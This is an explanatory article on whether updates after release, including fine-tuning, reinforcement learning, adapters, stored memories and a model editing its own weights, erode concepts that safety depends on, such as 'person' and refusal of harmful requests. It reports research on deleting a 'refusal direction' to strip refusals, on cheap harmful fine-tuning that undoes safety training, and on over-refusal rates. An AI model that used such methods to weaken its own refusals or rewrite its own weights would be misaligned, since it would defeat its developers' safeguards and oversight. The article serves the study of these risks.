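# Can continual learning erode the concepts an AI system's safety depends on?

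## How deployed models keep learning, and what counts as a safety-relevant concept

Continual learning is learning that goes on after a developer has released a system, without retraining it from scratch. For a long time, a language model stayed the same from its release until the next version. Companies now change released systems much more often, and the safety tests they ran before release cover only the system as it was then. Whether later versions stay safe depends in part on whether they keep certain concepts, such as "person" and "harm".

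ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is piloting in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair, and Brian has dementia. Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room to lead Brian through his exercises or remind him to eat and drink. Suppose a robot like this ran on a learned model, and its maker sent out a new version every week, trained on the previous week's recordings from people's homes. At least one manufacturer has ambitions of this kind. The Robot Report relays a claim by the company 1X that its humanoid NEO can collect its own data and learn new abilities from it.

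Many of such a robot's habits could change safely, such as its route to the kitchen or its grip on a cup. But it would still have to tell people from furniture and count everybody as a person, including Brenda in her wheelchair, Brian asleep under a blanket and a grandchild lying on the carpet. It would also have to slow down and keep its arm clear when it recognised a person, even in week thirty.

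### How a released system changes

The most familiar kind of update is the developer's own periodic retraining. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, divide it by stage: continual pre-training on new raw text, continual fine-tuning on new tasks, and continual alignment, in which the developer revises the model's preferences and safety limits. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. All of these stages alter the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The survey also gives the usual formal statement of the goal. For a series of tasks 1 to *T*, each with its own data *D*ₜ, the developer looks for weights θ that make the total error as small as possible:

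$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and 𝓛 the penalty for a wrong one. The sum covers old tasks as well as new ones, but at step *t* a developer usually trains mostly on the data for that step, which causes forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour. The formula protects a safety-relevant concept such as "treat people with care" only if somebody has included it in the sum as a task with its own examples and penalty.

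Some companies train far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor turns its users' reactions into a training signal and can release a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, as often as every five hours.

Customers change models too. In November 2026 Microsoft added tools to its Foundry platform that let businesses adapt supported models to their own data by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that each improvement then becomes the baseline for the next. A common and cheap way to customise a model is to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model. To a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, the adapter adds the product of two thin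 matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The customer trains the roughly 131,000 numbers in these two matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Since a provider can serve many adapters on one base model, there may be no single deployed model to test.

An assistant can also change while its weights stay fixed, if it stores notes, memories or instructions as text and reads them before later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, describes the trade-off. A change to the weights is quick to use afterwards but leaves no record of what it overwrote or how to restore it. Stored text takes more processing at each use, but people can inspect it and in principle reverse it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that practical systems increasingly mix the two. Their designers have yet to settle which should take precedence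 when a stored note and the weights conflict. Readable text can still do damage. For example, a household robot that stores the note "ignore the shape on the sofa, it is a pile of coats" could later ignore a person lying there.

All of these methods are in commercial use in late 2026, but a model that learns steadily from each new experience, as a human employee does, is still a research goal. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the experimental versions as toy models, far below the scale of a consumer product. Companies meanwhile rely on workarounds, many of which involve the text the model is given, called its context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing that context.

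One obstacle is the burden of each update, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) attributes mainly to outdated test results and approvals rather than computing time. After release, a model gathers a benchmark report, a red-team review (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each refers to one exact set of stored numbers, so if those numbers change, these documents, strictly speaking, describe a different model. The paper proposes a form of training that leaves the shipped file unchanged. The imagined robot has no such protection, so by week thirty its certificates would be thirty updates out of date.

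### A model that edits its own weights

The most radical method is still used only in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights. The model could also see its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and run itself up to 20 times to test changes. The software blocked gradients, the calculations ordinary training uses to adjust weights, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and write it as a short program.

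In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before they ended, while 96% of those that did end were correct. It compared its internal states on the two kinds of answer. It first edited late layers of the network, but dropped those edits because they made things worse. It then moved to an early layer, took the difference between its average states for 20 unfinished and 20 finished answers, and weakened the layer's output along that difference by 5%. Accuracy on 490 problems it had not seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A second procedure added an independent check before the model submitted anything. Under that procedure, its best edit raised a single kind of setting by 0.5 throughout the network and gained 6.6 points.

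These gains are real, but each came from a single edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the changes did not accumulate, and the experiment does not show what fifty edits in a row would do. In five of the first eight sessions under the second procedure, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 4-billion-parameter version broke itself in its own tests and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The experiment also rewarded accuracy in mathematics, which would not reveal a change in what a model is willing to help with.

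### The three parts of a concept

A safety-relevant concept is a distinction that a safe action depends on, such as person or object, harmful or harmless. It has three parts, and each can fail while the others hold:

- The **internal representation** is whatever differs inside the model when the concept applies. If it fails, the robot's camera images of people and of coat stands lead to the same internal pattern.
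- The **boundary** settles which cases the concept covers. If it fails, the robot still separates standing adults from furniture but puts Brian, under his blanket, with the furniture.
- The **link to action** is the effect that recognition has on behaviour. If it fails, the pattern for "person" is as clear as ever and the arm swings anyway.

These failures look the same to Brian, because the robot hits him in each case, but they need different repairs. More pictures of people under blankets would help with a faulty boundary but would do little for a robot that already recognises Brian and fails to act on it. "Drift" can mean a change in any of the parts over successive updates, so a claim that a concept has drifted is incomplete unless it specifies which part changed.

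This division is useful because different experiments measure different parts, and their results can conflict. The parts are not separate pieces of machinery, though. Nobody builds a component called "person" into a neural network, and where the boundary falls depends on both the representation and how later computation uses it.

### Directions and probes

Researchers measure a representation by looking at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next. At each layer, a typical language model has several thousand activations for each word or piece of a word. Researchers can treat these numbers as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

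If requests with a concept and requests without it tend to land in different regions of that space, the simplest summary is the line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. This is the concept direction. Write *h*(*x*) for the activations on input *x*, *A* for a set of examples with the concept and *B* for a set without it. The difference in means is then

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

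Suppose, for example, that a model has only two activations, and that harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The direction from harmless to harmful is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes them. Suppose an update then moves the harmful average to (2.6, 2.2) and leaves the harmless one in place. The new direction is (1.6, 1.2). It is as long as the old one, so the groups are as far apart as before, but it has turned by about 37 degrees. Researchers usually report such a turn as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for no turn and 0 for a right angle; here it is 0.8. The model has kept the distinction, but anything that still measures it along the old direction will underestimate the distance between the groups, at 1.6 instead of 2.

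Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used this formula with 112 harmful and 112 harmless requests to find the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they deleted it by replacing every activation *x* with *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*·*x*), where *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. In the two-number example, this sets the first number to zero. On harmful requests not used to find the direction, and before any further training, the deletion removed 69% of refusals in Meta's Llama-3-8B and 42% in Mistral-7B. The direction therefore helps to produce refusals, but more than half of Mistral's refusals remained without it.

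A difference in means also picks up everything else that differs between the two sets. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado drew their harmful requests from one public collection and their harmless ones from another, so some of what they measured may be a difference in style. Similarly, a "person" direction computed from photographs of people standing up could partly be a direction for "upright".

The model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues applied this same calculation to its unfinished answers. The calculation is not limited to unfinished answers, and a similar short program could weaken refusal.

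A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. The common linear kind computes a score by multiplying each activation by a fitted number and adding the results. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator chooses a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of harmless requests, then freezes both probe and threshold. Google researchers, whom Shire and Kim cite, have stated that their findings informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

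Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. A probe can have a high AUC even if its threshold is in the wrong place, because the AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A high AUC also doesn't mean that the model uses what the probe finds.

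### Refusal and its two error rates

For language models, the safe action is usually refusal, which means declining the request. Two rates measure its errors. The harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Either rate alone is misleading, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate of zero.

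Even before any update, models can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave 240 harmful requests to two widely used models. Mistral-7B complied with 125 of them (52.1%) and Llama-3-8B with 14 (5.8%). Of 500 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, Mistral refused 13.0% and Llama 72.4%. On an easier set of harmless look-alikes, both refused 4.8%, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

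A stable model is therefore not necessarily safe, since an update method that preserved Mistral's behaviour perfectly would also preserve its compliance with half of the harmful requests. The two rates also do not separate the boundary from the link to action, because a model may comply with a harmful request whether or not it recognises the request as harmful.

### Which concepts researchers have measured

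*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the widest survey so far of concepts across model updates. It covers harmfulness, privacy, high stakes and refusal. Duan trained probes on two models, of 2 and 7 billion weights, with up to 1,000 examples per concept, and then ran the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. Before any update, the typical AUC was 0.95 for harmfulness, 0.85 for privacy, 0.98 for high stakes and 0.99 for refusal.

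Duan's refusal probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, but it does not record whether the model refuses. The high-stakes examples came from matched templates that Duan wrote, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than the same score on real conversations would be.

Hardly anyone has made the same measurement for "person". The closest work is on privacy, but a privacy probe detects whether a text contains personal information such as a name or an address. A model could do that flawlessly and still not reliably recognize whether the shape under the blanket is a person. Most of the available numbers concern harmful requests in text-based language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. Applying them to a robot's concept of a person is an argument by analogy. The analogy is reasonable where a result is caused by how training alters weights, since a robot's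 model would learn in the same way, and weaker where the result depends on the particular requests in a test.

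## How new training overwrites old learning

The ordinary way a neural network learns can make it forget, even when the data is good and the developer makes no mistake. The network uses one set of weights for all its answers, and most weights affect many of them. Training measures the network's error on some examples and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. When the examples are all new, the error contains no term that rises when an old answer gets worse. Developers can add such a term by mixing in old examples or by penalising changes to important weights, but plain fine-tuning does neither. If the imagined household robot uses the same weights for towels and for people under blankets, training on a week of towel-folding recordings will adjust those weights for towels.

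Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first. Its accuracy fell sharply even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. Changing the size of the network, the learning rate (the size of each training step) or which connections were frozen did not solve the problem. The damage was catastrophic only when the network learned the two sets in sequence, which suggests that it had room for both. A year later, Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in networks that modelled recognition memory. As they learned more, they also got worse at telling items they had studied from items they had never seen.

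Researchers call the underlying trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. A lookup table is stable because adding an entry doesn't change the others, but it has no answer for a case it doesn't list. A neural network can handle cases it wasn't trained on because it uses the same weights for many examples, but this also means that training on new examples can change its old answers.

### A detector with two weights

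A toy person-detector shows the mechanism. Its first input is 1 if the camera sees an upright shape, and its second is 1 if the camera sees hooks. Like a linear probe, it scores these inputs with a weighted sum, where 1 means "person" and 0 means "not a person". Its weights start at *w* = (1, 0). A standing person has the input (1, 0) and correctly scores 1. A coat stand has the input (1, 1) and also scores 1, so the detector mistakes it for a person.

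Next, we train it on the coat stand alone, with 0 as the right answer. For the usual squared error, ½(*w*·*x* − *y*)², the gradient is (*w*·*x* − *y*)*x*, which here is (1, 1), so training lowers both weights equally. The smallest change that brings the coat stand's score to 0 subtracts 0.5 from each weight and gives *w* = (0.5, −0.5). The standing person now scores 0.5, although the new training data contained no people.

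In general, a smallest-change update of this kind alters the old answer by

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = -\,(\text{error on the new input}) \times \frac{x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}}{x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}}$$

which in this case is −1 × ½. The damage depends on the overlap between the two inputs. A hook on a bare wall, (0, 1), has no overlap with a standing person, so training on it could change only the second weight and the person would still score 1.

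The loss was also avoidable, since the weights (1, −1) give 1 for the person and 0 for the coat stand. Training reached (0.5, −0.5) instead because those weights fit the new data equally well and are closer to the starting point, at a distance of about 0.71 rather than 1. Staying close to the old weights therefore does not guarantee keeping the old answers.

The size of the update also matters. Suppose the detector reports a person whenever the score is above 0.5. If training stops once the coat stand's score has fallen to 0.4, the weights are (0.7, −0.3), the person scores 0.7, and the detector classifies both correctly. Training until the coat stand scores 0 improves no decision, and it lowers the person's score to 0.5, which is no longer above the threshold.

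### What happens to features inside the network

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, extend this picture to a network's internal representations. They treat a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* is present in the input, and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents it. These are concept directions of the kind introduced earlier, except that a layer usually holds more features than it has dimensions. They cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap and interfere. The paper measures how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity:

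$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If a layer has only two features, both of length 1, and an update turns one of them until the angle between them is 60 degrees, the turned feature's capacity falls to 0.8. If the update also halves that feature's length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers cannot restore this lost capacity.

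A feature can also keep its full capacity but become useless if its direction or strength changes while later layers remain tuned to the old values. This loss is easier to repair, because adjusting the later layers restores the behaviour.

The paper then derives how training on a new task moves a feature. In its simplified model, with a single output for the new task, the average change is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w$$

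where η is the learning rate, *w* is the weight vector that computes the new task's output, γⱼ is how much that output relies on feature *j*, Σᵢⱼ measures how strongly features *i* and *j* occur together in the new data, and βᵢ is how well feature *i* predicts the new answers. If feature *i* never occurs in the new data, both terms in the bracket are zero and the feature stays where it is. The exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step and so can fade unused features.

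To test this, Masip and colleagues trained a small model with 80 features in 20 dimensions on five tasks in turn. When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing. When they shared features, it lost 21% of its old accuracy if the features meant the same thing in both tasks, 33% if they meant opposite things, and 36% if the new task activated them but they didn't help with it. It is surprising that the loss was largest in the last case. A feature with an opposite meaning is still useful for the new task, whereas nothing in training preserves one that is active but uninformative.

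Much of the loss was repairable. When the features kept their meaning, a probe could still recover almost everything, because the features had only grown stronger than the old output weights were tuned for. Even the probe lost 16% when the meanings were opposite.

Forgetting got worse when the researchers added layers to the model. Tasks with shared features then destroyed nearly all of the old features' capacity, and even tasks with separate features caused some forgetting. The researchers conjecture that all the layers must stay coordinated to preserve a feature's direction, so a change in any one layer can weaken the feature. This is a bad sign for language models, which have dozens of layers, although the layers added in this test were purely linear, unlike a language model's.

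Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so the paper uses a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints and a separate direction for each feature in each checkpoint. This lets researchers follow a feature through training. The paper applies the crosscoder to a small image model that learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, and so on through five pairs. The most important features for each pair stayed active during later training but faded, and most did not overlap much more than before. Rebuilding the classifier from the features' new directions restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped on the others, which points to fading as the main cause of forgetting. In a variant with one shared classifier for all ten classes, features faded less and overlapped more. Earlier layers gained capacity as training went on.

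This study used one six-layer model and ten kinds of small photograph, so the balance between fading and overlap may well differ elsewhere. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that standard crosscoders consistently miss the features behind a narrow fine-tuning, because they favour the common features that help most in reconstructing activations. The paper's modified version found such features in ten test models of 1 to 9 billion weights. So if a standard crosscoder shows no change after a small update to a language model, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

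### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Most updates to language models use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, often a stronger model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training dozens of versions of two models with different settings. A language model with 3 billion weights learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a model with 7 billion weights learned to make a simulated robot pick up a can. As skill at the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the old skills, such as the robot's ability to open and close drawers, nearly unchanged, while supervised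 fine-tuning eroded them.

Their explanation is based on how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model must indicate whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The model currently answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. If training keeps only the correct answers it already gives, the model will answer "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as before. Of all the ways to answer correctly every time, this is the closest to the original model. Training on supervised labels might instead teach the model to answer "8" for every even digit, which is equally correct but much further from the original.

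The paper measures this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each answer and is zero when they agree. In a small digit-recognition network, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, which fits the two-weight example. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. When the researchers gave the small network the correct labels closest to its original answers, it forgot even less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning.

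*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in larger models. The table gives the change on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
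| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Those gaps are very large, and for about a year they looked like a strong argument for updating deployed models by reinforcement learning. Two later papers suggest that much of the gap came from the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the case of Llama 8B and general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches (the groups of examples behind each step), supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.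 When they taught Qwen 7B to use software tools, the gentler settings reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points and the loss on the old ones by 9.27 points.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tried a lower learning rate in a form of supervised training that used the original model's own correct answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model fell short on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found settings that did well at both, partly because they tested old skills as well as the new one when choosing them. A developer who looks only at the new task will tend to pick settings that cause more forgetting.

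*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained small models to imitate larger ones and changed one factor at a time, including whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the text. On-policy text, which the small model writes itself, did help the small models with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

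The choice of teacher also affects how much a model forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a larger Qwen model's answers had much less widespread forgetting than a Gemma model trained on the same answers. After supervised training, the Qwen model beat the reinforcement-trained models on one difficult science test.

Distance from the original model also predicts forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. Chen, Razin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two updates moved the model almost equally far by a related measure, but one kept 83% of the old performance and the other 95%. *OPDArena* (2026) reports that change outside the new task tracks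 forgetting more consistently than change within it. These results weaken the original rule's appeal as a simple check that needs no old test data.

Evidence from inside the models is more limited. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, components that move information between words, in one model with 3 billion weights. After two rounds of training, the supervised version kept 59.0% of the heads in the original circuit. The reinforcement-trained version kept 72.5%, even though its answers had moved further from the original model's. However, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the supervised model, so the experiment compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

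On balance, reinforcement learning seems to tolerate careless settings better than supervised training does. But in simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, a model trained with it also began to forget when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. A supervised update with gentle settings can be about as safe for old skills as reinforcement learning, provided somebody tests those skills.

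### Model size and averages that hide losses

Larger models have more room for separate features and probably forget less, but the effect is too small and uneven to rely on. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 publicly released models with the versions they came from, on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what laboratory studies of continual learning had led researchers to expect, and it was usually somewhat lower in larger models. Supervised and reinforcement-trained models behaved similarly. Some models, such as those trained heavily on code alone, forgot a good deal. The paper also cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more.

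The paper's method of counting is as useful as its results. It counts the questions that a model answered correctly before an update and wrongly afterwards, then subtracts the number expected from lucky guesses. An average score would miss many of these losses, because a model that loses 10 questions out of 100 and gains 10 others keeps the same average. Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a robot that got better at noticing toddlers but worse at noticing wheelchair users would be less safe for Brenda, even though its score for detecting people could be unchanged.

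### Skills that come back

Some of what these tests record as forgetting is reversible. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues coined the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model appears to have lost a skill but regains it after very little further training. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings, including a study by Kotha and colleagues in which a well-chosen prompt was enough to restore the skill. According to that study, fine-tuning had changed which task the model inferred it was being given, but the ability remained.

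When asked who was president of the United States, the coding models that Harmon and colleagues examined might answer and then continue into computer code, sometimes with the answer buried inside it. The test scored these responses as wrong even though the model had retained the answer. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the toy features, which a probe could still find after the model's accuracy had dropped.

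This quick recovery makes repair easier but does much less for safety until the repair happens. A robot that could relearn to stop for Brian from ten examples will still hit him if nobody notices that it needs retraining. The recovery also shows that tests of behaviour alone overstate how much knowledge an update destroys.

### Which safety concepts are most exposed

These findings suggest that new training is most likely to damage a safety concept when the new data rarely require that concept but the new tasks constantly use its features. This is an inference, since none of the experiments above followed a concept such as "person" through a series of updates.

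Rarity in the new data should do little harm by itself. In the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, features that never occur in the new data receive no gradient. If a feature responded only to human faces, a week of laundry recordings without faces would leave it nearly untouched, apart from weight decay. The features needed to recognise Brian asleep under his blanket are at greater risk, because cloth draped over a rounded shape appears all through the laundry recordings. This keeps those features active, but nothing in the recordings trains the robot to tell a covered man from a pile of washing. This is the active but uninformative case, which lost 36%.

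Training can also erode old learning when old and new tasks share one set of outputs, as in a robot that is always choosing between "carry on" and "stop". If nobody gets in the robot's way in the new recordings, "stop" is never the right answer, and training pushes down whatever probability the model gives it. According to the derivation in Masip and colleagues, this push is proportional to that probability under the standard loss used in classification. A moment when the robot gave "stop" a 30% chance would therefore push about thirty times as hard as one when it gave 1%, other things being equal. Harmless scenes that look slightly dangerous would do the most to weaken the robot's tendency to stop.

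The evidence only partly fits this prediction. The image model fits it, since its old features stayed active while their usefulness for the current task changed, and they faded. The released models in Harmon and colleagues forgot the most about culture and general knowledge, categories full of rarely used facts, but nobody measured how much those facts shared features with the new training. In deeper toy models, even tasks with separate features caused some forgetting, which counts against the simple version of the argument. According to the learning-rate results, an exposed concept also need not be lost if the update is gentle.

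The large comparisons of training methods by Chen, Razin and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues included refusal of harmful requests among the old skills tested, but their main measures of forgetting average the refusal results with those for other skills, such as mathematics and general knowledge. In the nine-part average that Joshi and colleagues used to choose settings, an 18-point fall in refusals would lower the average by 2 points if the other scores stayed the same.

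## What a series of harmless updates does to safe behaviour

Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's rules forbid, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Another collection, Dolly, did slightly less damage.

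Most of the paper is about attackers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it give the worst kind of answer to 88.8% of the requests. Harmless data did much less damage, but customers who train on it have no reason to expect any. The researchers imagined a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never tests the result.

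Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model might be forgetting its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its habit of declining requests. In the second case, the model may recognise harm as well as ever but be more eager to help.

Later experiments confirmed the effect and showed that it takes little data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions. Both models complied with substantially more harmful requests in every case, though the size of the increase varied with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the small Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Compliance rose much less when it trained on its own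 answers to the same questions, which suggests that the unfamiliar answers caused most of the increase.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 harmless examples. The models had complied with almost no harmful requests before this training, but afterwards they complied with up to 85.7%, while their accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most with safety training, so a developer could not prevent this damage just by filtering out a few bad examples.

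### Three updates in six orders

These experiments each tested a single round of fine-tuning, but a deployed model may go through many. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering multiple-choice science questions. They made three passes over each task's 5,000 examples. Each update was a LoRA adapter, which they merged into the model before training the next.

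The researchers ran the three tasks in all six possible orders. After each update, they repeated the test of 240 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. Before the first update, Mistral had complied with 52.1% of the requests and Llama with 5.8%. The table gives the percentage each model complied with after the updates.

| Order of training | Mistral: 1st update | 2nd | 3rd | Llama: 1st update | 2nd | 3rd |
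|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
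| Average | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

Both models ended less safe than they began in all six orders. On average, the first update did the most damage. Llama's average rate rose by about 17 points after the first update, 7 after the second and 4 after the third, while Mistral's fell slightly after the third. This could mean that the damage levels off, which would reassure anyone running a robot that gets weekly updates. But three updates are too few to tell, and Llama's average was still rising.

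The order of the updates made a large difference. Llama's harmful compliance rate finished at 19.6% in one order and 52.1% in another, after training on the same examples. Both models did worst when the science questions came last. When code came last, it lowered harmful compliance in all four runs, by 2.5 to 15 points, but never back to where it started. Yet the same code data raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first.

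Updating on code therefore seems to move a model towards a certain level of compliance, whatever its level before. Llama's rate after a code update was always between 19.6% and 30.4%. The science questions don't fit this pattern. They raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last. The study doesn't establish why. A developer who tests an update only on the original model can be badly misled about what it will do to a model that has already had two others.

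Some of the variation is due to chance. When the researchers repeated one order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, far less than the gaps between the best and worst orders. With a second seed, Mistral again did worst when the questions came last (74.8%) and best when code came last (66.9%), but the gap was narrower. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also reports that order mattered in sequences of four tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on randomly chosen examples ended at 7.8% harmful compliance in one order and 15.5% in another. But the first order was worse under a method that penalises changes to important weights, so the safest order may depend on the training method.

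Harmful compliance also rises over a series of updates when the subject stays the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on one part after another. Harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A single update on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of training steps, had raised it by 7.1 points for Mistral and 24.6 for Llama. Splitting the data therefore led to a larger increase for Mistral and made little difference for Llama. Each figure comes from one run, but the results give no reason to think that several small updates are safer than one large one.

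A third model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, held up much better. Its rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%, an increase less than a quarter of Llama's average. The rate rose in all six orders, ending between 5.8% and 15.4%. Nobody has shown which difference between the models explains Gemma's smaller increase.

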